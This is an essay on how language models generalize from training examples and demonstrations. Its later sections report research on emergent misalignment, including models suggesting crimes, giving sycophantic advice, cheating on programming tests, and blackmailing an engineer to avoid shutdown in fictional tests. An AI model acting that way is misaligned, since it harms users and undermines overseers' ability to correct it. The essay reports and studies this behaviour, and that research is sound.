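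In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on sets of one million examples, varying the number of different instructions in each set. Each instruction was a rule for replacing the first occurrence of one string of letters with another, so "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". A set with 300 rules had about 3,300 different inputs for each rule, while a set with 100,000 rules had ten. The researchers then tested the models on rules that were not in the training data.

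Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, however many examples of each rule they had, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

In a variant of the task, some rules did not apply to their input, and the correct response was to return the input unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned the input unchanged for every new rule, even when the rule applied. This was the most common single behaviour in their training data. If 10% of 100,000 examples need no change and the rest are divided evenly among 100 rules, 10,000 examples show an unchanged input and 900 show each rule being applied.

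Training on many rules also helps less if most of them are rare. When a few rules accounted for most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules became much worse at applying new ones, while models trained on 10,000 or more were hardly affected.

Even thousands of training rules can have too little variety. In another experiment, every string in the training rules followed a pattern, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated sequence (abcabc) or a sequence that alternates with its mirror image (abccbaabc). Models trained on one of these patterns could apply new rules with as much repetition as the training rules, but they scored zero on rules with less. Combining the first two patterns did not help. Models trained on all three did well on rules with no pattern after training on 5,000 rules, but not after training on 500.

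The inputs matter as well as the rules. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, varied how often the string to replace occurred in each training input, then tested the models on inputs in which it occurred between one and 20 times. The table gives their accuracy with new rules:

| Occurrences in each training input | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
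|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With varied inputs, 500 rules were almost as good as 2,000 rules with one occurrence each. The number of rules a model needs therefore varies, even for this one simple task.

This result is even less of a guide to large pretrained models. The small transformers were trained from scratch, so the million examples had to teach them what a rule is as well as how to apply one. A language model's pretraining data already includes many instructions. Zhang and colleagues point out that most such models can already replace strings accurately, which makes it hard to tell what fine-tuning has added. Llama-3 8B, for example, needed only eight demonstrations to learn to make every sum one too high, though this was a single new rule rather than 400.

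Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Llama-2 7B a harder task: replacing a word in a sentence and encrypting the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. Every training set had 40,000 examples. The model again did better on new instructions when it had trained on a larger number of different instructions. When it had trained on only a few, it could handle only the sentences that needed no change. So variety also helped a pretrained model, but the thresholds from the small transformers do not predict how much variety it needs.

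### The same idea tested on code

In *ONLY-IF* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to write programs. They replaced some of the programming exercises in its training set with general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. The scores are averages over two sets of programming problems and a stricter version of each:

| Programming examples | General examples | Average score |
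|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2% |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2% |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1% |
| 17,000 | 3,000 | 66.2% |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 66.0% |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5% |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4% |

Replacing 2,000 programming examples with general ones improved the score by 2.9 points, while adding 55,000 programming examples improved it by 2.2. The difference between the gains is too small to mean much. The rise and fall in the score as the share of general examples grows is better evidence. A second model, CodeQwen, showed a similar pattern, scoring 65.4% with programming examples only, 68.1% with 2,000 general examples and 66.0% with 4,000.

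The same paper reports a larger effect for Mistral-7B, trained as a general assistant. After training on 20,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic, the model averaged 39.1% on a broad collection of tests. Quadrupling the number of problems raised this only to 41.7%, but replacing half of the original 20,000 with varied instructions from another dataset raised it to 44.9%. Much of that gain came from one test of whether a model follows precise instructions, where the score rose from 25.3% to 43.9%. Without this test, the average rose by less than two points. The varied data probably helped more by covering something this test required, which the original problems lacked, than by being varied in general.

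### Choosing demonstrations by their parts

Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, developed a way to choose demonstrations that together contain the parts of the answer. Their tasks turn a request into a formal query that a computer can run. Take the request "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor". In a simplified notation, with a placeholder for the name, the right query is

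book(attendee(supervisor(name)))

Suppose there is room for two demonstrations, and the pool of solved examples is as follows:

| Request | Query |
|---|---|
| Book a meeting with Jake | book(attendee(name)) |
| Book a meeting with Ana | book(attendee(name)) |
| Book a meeting with Jake on Monday | book(attendee(name), day(date)) |
| Who is Ana's supervisor? | supervisor(name) |

Choosing the two requests most similar to the new one would give the two about meetings with Jake. Neither shows the model how to write "supervisor" in a query. The covering method instead works like this:

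1. A small model, fine-tuned on the pool, drafts a query for the new request. The draft can be wrong as a whole and still contain most of the right parts.
2. The algorithm lists every connected piece of the draft, from single symbols such as "supervisor" to the entire query, and sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. It goes down the list to the first piece that occurs in the pool. No example contains a connected piece of three or more symbols from this query, so the first match is "book(attendee)". Of the examples with this piece, the algorithm takes the one with the most similar request, "Book a meeting with Jake".
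4. It crosses off all the pieces that this example contains and removes any example with the same query, which eliminates "Book a meeting with Ana".
5. It continues down the list. The next piece in the pool is "supervisor(name)", so it adds "Who is Ana's supervisor?"

The two demonstrations now contain everything except the link between "attendee" and "supervisor", which the model has to supply.

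Levy and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's Codex, using 24 demonstrations per prompt. In one test, the requests combined calendar events with questions about who works for whom, and the pool of candidate demonstrations had only 32 such requests. In another, the questions were about US geography and required longer queries than any in the pool.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Calendar and staff combined | Longer geography queries |
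|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.0% | 30.7% |
| Most similar to the request | 50.3% | 64.3% |
| Relevant, but unlike one another | 59.7% | 74.3% |
| To cover the words of the request | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| To cover the pieces of the drafted query | 73.5% | 72.7% |

Random demonstrations are varied, but they were almost useless on the calendar test. Variety helps only if the demonstrations include parts that the answer needs. Each score comes from three runs of 100 requests, but the gap between the similarity and covering methods was just as large on the full calendar test, where the similarity method scored 49.6% and the covering method scored 75.1%.

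Compared with choosing the most similar demonstrations, the covering method mainly supplied more of the right query's connected pieces, rather than more of its symbols. In a version of the calendar test with only eight combined examples in the pool, the covering demonstrations contained 87% of the pieces and 95% of the symbols, while the similar ones contained 70% of the pieces and 93% of the symbols. Four covering demonstrations also worked about as well as 24 similar ones.

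The method fails when the draft is bad. With no combined examples in the pool, the small model never drafted a correct query, and choosing demonstrations to cover the pieces of its drafts gave 0.3% accuracy, compared with 17.0% for choosing similar ones. Covering the words of the request, which needs no draft, reached 35.3%. On a synthetic dataset with a small vocabulary, even random demonstrations beat similar ones, by 69.4% to 61.8%, perhaps because almost any 24 examples contained most of the parts.

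### When having the parts is not enough

Training on the parts of a task makes new combinations of them easier for a model but does not guarantee success. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 500 new two-step programs, with 64 attempts at each. The model solved 25.1% of the programs whose outer operation had also appeared in one-step training programs, and 13.2% of the others.

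In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) examined why models sometimes succeed on new combinations and sometimes fail completely. They trained small transformers on sequences of operations, such as keeping only the vowels in a string or finding its most common letter. Models trained only on the final outputs often did well on new sequences, but much of this success was misleading because different sequences can have the same effect. For "banana", keeping the vowels and then finding the most common letter gives "a", and so does the reverse order, so a model that has learned one order can answer the other without combining the operations.

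These models scored 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training set and 4% when none did. They scored zero in a separate test with random letter-substitution tables, where no two sequences have the same effect. Models that also learned the result of every step were nearly perfect on new sequences, as long as these had the same number of steps as the training sequences. A set of examples can therefore contain all the necessary parts and still not teach a model to handle new sequences if the model doesn't work through the parts one at a time.

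It also matters where the parts occur. Pruthi and colleagues measured how far the positions of the operations differed between training and testing with

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{f} P_{\text{test}}(f, j)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{test}}(f, j)}{P_{\text{train}}(f, j)}.$$

Here k is the number of steps, and P(f, j) is the share of sequences with operation f at step j. The measure is zero if each operation is equally common in training and testing at every step. It grows without limit as an operation becomes rare in training at a step where the test uses it. Accuracy fell steadily as $D_{\text{pos}}$ rose, including in the models that had learned every step.

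Llama-3 8B, a pretrained model, showed a related pattern when fine-tuned to predict the outputs of computer programs. It improved substantially when the training set contained other programs that did the same thing as the test program, but only slightly otherwise. Real programs differ in many ways at once, so this result cannot isolate the cause as the small experiments do.

Covering every combination in training soon becomes impossible, but covering pairs may be enough. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) found that small training sets gave poor results on new sequences of subtasks, even when every subtask had appeared in training. Success was strongly related to how many pairs of subtasks had appeared together, and models could perform well without training on every full sequence.

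### Widening the range at a fixed budget

Models that use tools, such as web search or a medical database, offer a test of variety closer to practical use. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated training tasks for such models from 373 working tools, some general and some for finance, biology, medicine or academic research. It runs the tools first and then writes a question whose answer follows from the results, so every task has a solution. Each task has its own set of 15 to 50 tools.

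In one series of experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters on 12,000 examples and widened the range of tools from one subject to four. In another, they used only web search and browsing but increased the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000. On unfamiliar tests, the model trained with tools from four subjects did better than the one trained on 48,000 examples. But the two series also used different tasks, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

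A better-controlled comparison used two series that both started with finance tools and grew to 48,000 examples. One series added only new selections of finance tools, while the other also added tools from other subjects. The number of different selections grew at a similar rate in both, but performance improved faster and took longer to level off in the series with other subjects. As with the patterned strings, adding another family helped more than rearranging members of one family.

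Training on a narrow range of tools can make a model worse at other tasks. On tasks with medical records, the original Qwen3 model scored 38.4%, while WebExplorer-8B, a version that another team had trained for web research, scored 17.8%. The version trained on the full range of tools, then trained further with rewards for correct answers, scored 57.3%. Specialised training was slightly better in software engineering, where a model trained for that purpose scored 19.5% and the broadly trained one scored 18.3%.

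The solutions in a training set can vary even when the problems do not. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compared two sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar sequences. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on each set, then gave both versions the same further training with rewards. On types of puzzle absent from the fine-tuning data, the version trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts. The researchers deliberately drew the similar set from one dense region of the pool, so this result compares two extremes. But their method for selecting varied solutions also beat random selection on three public datasets.

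### Learning from one question

One recent result seems to contradict the need for variety. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single mathematics question for hundreds of steps, and it kept improving on other questions. They used on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model writes an answer and a "teacher" model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

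Fu and colleagues explain the result through the states that the student passes through, where a state is the question plus the answer so far. They grouped the states from a run on the full dataset into K = 200 clusters by their meaning, and measured how many clusters a smaller set of questions reached:

$$\text{Cov}(S) = \frac{1}{K}\,\left|\{c(s) : s \in S\}\right|.$$

S is the set of states that the student visits and c(s) is the cluster of state s, so the formula gives the share of clusters visited at least once. The table also includes average accuracy on three mathematics tests after 300 steps:

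| Training questions | Clusters of states reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 59.1% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 66.9% |
| 16 on similar subjects | 76.8% | 69.9% |
| 16 on different subjects | 98.9% | 70.9% |
| About 17,000 | 100% | 70.8% |

Sixteen varied questions matched the full dataset, but the table only partly supports the idea that coverage of states determines accuracy. Going from one question to 16 similar ones raised accuracy by three points and coverage by about five. Replacing the similar questions with varied ones raised accuracy by only one point, although coverage rose by 22.

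The student also had more to learn from than the phrase "one question" implies. It wrote 64 new answers at every step, or 19,200 over 300 steps, and the teacher supplied probabilities for every token. Fine-tuning on one demonstration, by contrast, gives a model a single fixed output. When Fu and colleagues instead reused a fixed collection of answers to the same question, accuracy rose as they increased the number of different answers from one to 64.

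The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Training on ordinary chat messages, or on an almost empty prompt that started the student reasoning, gave results within about a point of training on real mathematics questions. The student needed variety in the reasoning it produced, and a small set of inputs could lead to plenty of it. The teacher was also a further-trained model from the same family as the student, so the student may have had relatively little new to learn.

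### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Current models can take hundreds of demonstrations in one prompt. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance generally rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Under that pattern, going from 10 to 20 demonstrations helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000. GPT-4o improved less steadily.

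Large numbers of demonstrations seem most useful when the task has many parts to cover. *AdapShot* (2026) cites work by Bertsch and colleagues in which accuracy kept rising as they added demonstrations, particularly on tasks with many possible labels. A prompt for a task with 50 labels needs at least 50 demonstrations to show each label once. Unfamiliar rules may also require many demonstrations. Most of de Wynter's tasks with arbitrary symbols needed 50 or 100 to reach their best accuracy.

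When the model already knows the task, extra demonstrations can be useless or harmful. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 250 to 400 demonstrations of mathematics and science problems. The model did no better than with eight demonstrations, and it made more formatting errors. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), two Gemini models stopped improving on algebra tasks at about ten demonstrations and in most cases got worse beyond 50.

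Too many examples can lower a model's accuracy even when they are all relevant. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, found this in some of the models they asked to classify software requirements, and the best number of examples differed between models. Accuracy can also fall from the start, as *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports for Llama 3.3 70B, which got sharply worse with a few demonstrations and partly recovered with more.

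Part of the harm comes from prompt length itself. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), two ways of lengthening prompts both improved accuracy at first, but as the prompts grew, accuracy fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. A long prompt can also contain many examples that contribute little. In *From Few to Many* (2025), a few well-chosen demonstrations could match or beat the full set on three reasoning tasks.

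### What to vary first with ten examples

These results support choosing examples to cover the parts of the answer. A user can first list the labels, fields or steps that correct outputs will need, then make sure that each appears in at least one example. For the company with the mailbox, a first example of a legal threat is more useful than a ninth billing complaint, because it supplies a missing part and is evidence that the style of reply is not only for billing.

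The next thing to vary is which features occur together. If every billing complaint is short and every legal threat is long, the model cannot tell whether the length or the subject determines the reply. Three subjects, three lengths and three tones make 27 combinations, which is too many for ten examples, but nine are enough to include every pair:

| Subject | Short email | Medium email | Long email |
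|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | polite | angry | confused |
| Delivery | angry | confused | polite |
| Legal threat | confused | polite | angry |

Each subject occurs with every length and every tone, and each length occurs with every tone. The tenth example could show how to combine two parts, for instance in a reply to a customer who disputes a bill and threatens to sue. The evidence for covering pairs comes from robots and small transformers, so a grid like this is a reasonable but unproven starting point for language models.

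A user with a larger pool of solved examples can choose a new set for each input, as Levy and colleagues did. It is easier to choose examples that together cover the words of the request, because this doesn't require drafting an answer first. In either case, the best number of demonstrations varies so much between models and tasks that it is worth setting aside a few unusual inputs and testing the prompt on them with no demonstrations, with five and with ten.

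## Why do some narrow training sets change behaviour broadly?

Choosing examples to cover the parts of an answer makes sense if a model tends to fail on whatever its examples leave out. But fine-tuning on a single kind of request can also change how a model responds to unrelated requests, including ones it used to handle well. Such results are the strongest evidence against the idea that models stay close to their examples.

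### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developer and users intend.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and tested them with 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.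 All the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct ones did. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested several crimes to a user who needed money quickly. Mixtures of correct and wrong answers also had this effect, depending on the share of wrong ones.

The wrong answers came from a model told to be wrong, so they might have carried other traces of that model's behaviour. To test this, the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, on its own answers, using only a score that was higher for wrong answers than right ones. It still became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. Since a score contains far less information than a written answer, they concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

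Emergent misalignment does not always occur. Wang and colleagues found that training on human-written text caused it only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples from one dataset lowered the misalignment rate by five percentage points or raised it by ten, depending on which examples the researchers removed.

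How easily the effect disappears is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that recovery seemed almost immediate, but that this result depended on superficial properties of the data. When the researchers evened out these properties without changing the meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

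### Side effects of harmless data

Betley and colleagues later reported similar effects from harmless data and called them "weird generalization". In one case, training on outdated names for birds led a model to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) repeated another case by training Qwen3-14B to answer numbers with place names, such as Danzig, the German name for a city that is now Polish. The data contained no nationalist text, yet the model began to bring up German nationalism unprompted.

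Researchers had found such datasets by accident or built them by hand until Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They found 6,575 datasets, each with only about 150 examples, that read like ordinary training data but caused one of eight unexpected behaviours. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

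These datasets show that 150 ordinary-looking examples can have surprising effects, but not that they usually do. The datasets came from a search for such effects, and a dataset could qualify even if the behaviour became only slightly more common. But datasets not selected this way can also have side effects. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest after deployment.

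### Eight examples in a prompt

Even 150 examples are more than a handful. Afonin and colleagues (2026) showed that emergent misalignment can also arise from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. They attributed it to a conflict between being safe and following the context.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which aspect of the context matters. Each prompt contained eight pieces of bad advice, on either finance or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 test questions. The advice appeared either as demonstrations of how an assistant responds or, with identical wording, in documents for the model to consult. They repeated this with ten separate sets of examples for each subject.

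Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with documents. With demonstrations, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The difference was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. For finance, for example, the rates on these questions were 28.6% with demonstrations and 1.1% with documents.

The researchers then varied the presentation of the same financial advice:

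| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| As documents | 0% |
| As documents, with a request to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |
| As a log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| As a log of an assistant's answers, with the same request | 52.3% |

The advice changed behaviour broadly only when it was harmful and the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. Question-and-answer layout alone had no effect when the prompt labelled the pairs as bad examples. This fits the Bayesian account, in which the meaning of an example depends on how it came to be in the prompt. Under that account, advice given as a demonstration is evidence of how the assistant should behave, while the same advice in a document is mainly evidence of what somebody wrote.

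However, the effect varies greatly between models. For Grok 4.1, the difference between demonstrations and documents was only 10.9 points with financial advice, and several other leading and open models showed none.

### The cheapest change that fits

In the earlier email example, five billing complaints made it almost certain that the style of reply was only for billing. The 6,000 requests for code are similar evidence that bad answers are only for code, but fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for using that evidence, because the loss doesn't depend on how probable the inputs are. The narrow and broad rules therefore fit equally well, as they did for the emails copied from the billing inbox, and the result depends on which rule is easier for the model to adopt.

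A model may find it easier to strengthen a trait it already represents than to learn a new habit that applies only to code. Here is a deliberately simple illustration. Let the model's tendency to give a harmful answer be

$$s = k a + b c,$$

where c is 1 for coding requests and 0 for all others. The weight a sets the strength of a general trait, k is how strongly that trait affects answers, and b is a new habit specific to coding. Both a and b start at zero. Each training step on a coding example changes a in proportion to k, and b in proportion to 1. If the steps add up to G, then a = kG and b = G, so the tendency rises by $(k^2 + 1)G$ on coding requests and by $k^2 G$ on everything else. The share of the change that spreads is therefore

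$$\frac{k^2}{k^2 + 1}.$$

The share of the change that spreads to other kinds of request depends on k, the strength of the model's existing representation of the trait. If k is 1, half the change spreads, and if k is 3, 90% does. Good answers to other kinds of request would reduce this spread, but the training set contains none.

There is direct evidence that such traits exist inside models. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. The "toxic persona" feature had a particularly strong effect. (A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour, like that of a character.) Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the feature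 becomes active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the model's representations before any narrow fine-tuning, which addresses the possible objection that fine-tuning created these features. But fine-tuning also changes the model in many other ways. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), fine-tuning made features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play more active and features for refusal and empathy less active, but most of the features that changed had no apparent connection to alignment.

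If traits spread more easily than mistakes, examples that clearly express a trait should have broader effects. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to questions about health, careers and cars that either expressed a malicious character or were simply incorrect. The malicious answers caused far more misalignment on other questions and left general knowledge intact. The incorrect answers caused almost no misalignment but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. A wrong answer could come from malice or ignorance, and these two models perhaps learned ignorance, whereas GPT-4o learned malice from similar data.

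### Is it really a change of persona?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, using 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 questions from real chats. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of each test question was from the average representation of the training questions.

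The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relationship for individual questions is probably weaker. But they found the same pattern in many layers.

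Misalignment also depended on the format of the training data. It fell by about half on average when the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content. By contrast, the effect of an instruction to adopt an evil persona did not decline with distance. When the researchers took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

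This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but it is compatible with strengthening a trait more on some questions than on others. In the simple formula, a single feature affects all answers equally. A real model has many features, some relevant to every question and others only to requests for advice or code. Fine-tuning would change many of them at once, and answers would change more for questions that shared more of these features with the training data.

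### Predicting the spread to other subjects

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a way to predict how often a behaviour will occur outside the subject of the training examples. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on examples of unsafe or sycophantic (excessively agreeable) advice. The standard training set had 2,048 examples, and for one model they tried sets of up to 6,144.

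Their method uses the probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The result is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that percentage of the curve lies. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1 and that of 98% is about 2. After this transform, the rates inside and outside the training subject fall roughly on a straight line:

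$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour in the training subject, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share in another subject. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads to the other subject as the model learns it, and the intercept α sets the height of the line.

Suppose that a model trained on unsafe medical advice gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 31% of questions about home repairs. The probits are 0 and −0.5, so α is −0.5. These two rates are invented, but for β we can use 0.63, the slope that Mukherjee and colleagues measured between these subjects when they trained only the first three layers. If further training raises the medical rate to 90%, which has a probit of 1.28, the prediction for home repairs is

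$$-0.5 + 0.63 \times 1.28 \approx 0.31,$$

and a probit of 0.31 corresponds to 62%.

Training only the last three layers reduced the slope to 0.37. If the intercept α stays the same, the prediction falls from 62% to 49%, but the real effect can be larger because α may change too. Among models that had learned unsafe behaviour about equally well, with rates of at least 50% in the training subject, those trained on the last layers typically had rates 28 points lower in other subjects. The researchers don't know why the choice of layers matters so much for unsafe behaviour. It made little difference to sycophancy, which was generally about as common outside the training subject as inside it.

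Most other training choices moved models along the line without changing its slope much. For example, stopping earlier reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour. This seems to contradict *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where early stopping usually prevented misalignment but kept more than 90% of task performance. Part of the explanation may be that the line is curved when drawn in ordinary percentages, so a small drop inside the subject can go with a much larger drop outside it. In the example with a slope of 0.63, when the medical rate falls from 99% to 90%, the home-repair rate falls from 83% to 62%.

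The line also gives useful predictions for models the researchers did not use to fit it, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. But it mostly describes bad advice spreading to other kinds of advice, which is less surprising than malice in unrelated conversations. The researchers classed 25.4% of answers on medicine and home repairs as unsafe, but only 4.3% of the same answers counted as misaligned under the stricter criteria of Betley and colleagues. The rates still followed a line under those criteria.

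### Spread from one context to another

A behaviour can also spread between contexts while the type of request stays the same. A model fine-tuned under one system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) may show the trained behaviour under others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by fine-tuning 120 models, using two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and cheating on programming tests.

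For a model trained under system prompt s, let B(s′; s) be how often it shows the behaviour under system prompt s′. The researchers define the narrowness of what it learned as

$$\Delta(s) = B(s; s) - \text{the average of } B(s'; s) \text{ over other prompts } s'.$$

If the model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under the training prompt and in an average of 30% under the other prompts, the narrowness is 60 percentage points.

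One proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona, which it shows without a system prompt and which influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training in a context close to the default would change this shared persona and so spread the behaviour, while training in a distant context would change only a local persona. Distance was measured before any fine-tuning, by comparing the model's average internal state under each system prompt with its state under the default. Greater distance correlated with narrower learning, at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

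In a further experiment, the researchers changed the distance directly. They first trained the model to respond under a "playful" persona as it would under another persona, then taught it a behaviour under the playful one.

| Responses the playful persona first learned to match | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
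| The default persona's | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| An "angel" persona's | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |

Matching the default persona made all three behaviours spread more widely, which is stronger evidence than the correlations. But matching the angel persona also broadened the learning, perhaps because this also moved the playful persona closer to the default.

### The same training from different checkpoints

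The effect of fine-tuning also depends on exactly when pretraining stopped. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a series of checkpoints, versions of a model saved during pretraining, and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pretraining progressed.

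Copying from prompts was just as unstable. In one test, the demonstrations were correct sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the model then had to solve a sum whose answer was 8. A model that continued the sequence would answer 4. OLMo3-32B's accuracy on such tests was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Another test gave the model 90 to 102 harmless facts about a historical figure, written as the figure's answers to questions. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B could name the person about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that also required other knowledge about them, such as the name of their doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

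The results are not just random noise, since one extra training step hardly changed them and accuracy on ordinary tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the network, and that recent pretraining data may determine which prevails. Studies of emergent misalignment may therefore disagree partly because their models stopped pretraining at different points.

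### What spreads and what does not

A model that shows emergent misalignment can still be imitating its examples. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, tended to answer other questions with code too, which probably lowered its misalignment score. Both the format and the attitude of the examples had spread. These results contradict the expectation that a model will revert to the prior on inputs unlike its examples.

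Style and traits can spread because they can affect almost any answer, and the model can already produce them. GPT-4o could already give malicious answers, so training only had to make it give them more often. Good behaviour can spread in the same way. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) found that training models on two narrow areas of safety also made them safer in others.

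New facts and skills are different from traits because the model has to learn specific content and how to use it. For example, a model that has learned from fine-tuning that someone directed a film may still fail to name the director when given the film, and strengthening a trait does not teach it that connection. A model fine-tuned on curt replies to a company's billing complaints may also become curt about deliveries, but it will not have learned the company's delivery policy.

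## What makes behaviour carry beyond the demonstrations?

If bad advice about cars can make a model malicious in general, a limited set of good examples might make it behave well in general. Developers depend on something like this, because nobody can write a demonstration for every situation in which a model could do harm. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the company's search for training data that would change this behaviour without merely teaching Claude to pass the test.

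### Right actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy, training on scenarios like those in the test. They had Claude write thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the unethical option. The share of misaligned actions, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

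The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without it. The actions were no more correct than before, but the responses contained more reasoning about ethics. One included the point that changing performance data would be falsification, and a plan to object to an unfair decision through proper channels. Training on the best of these sets reduced misaligned actions to about 3%.

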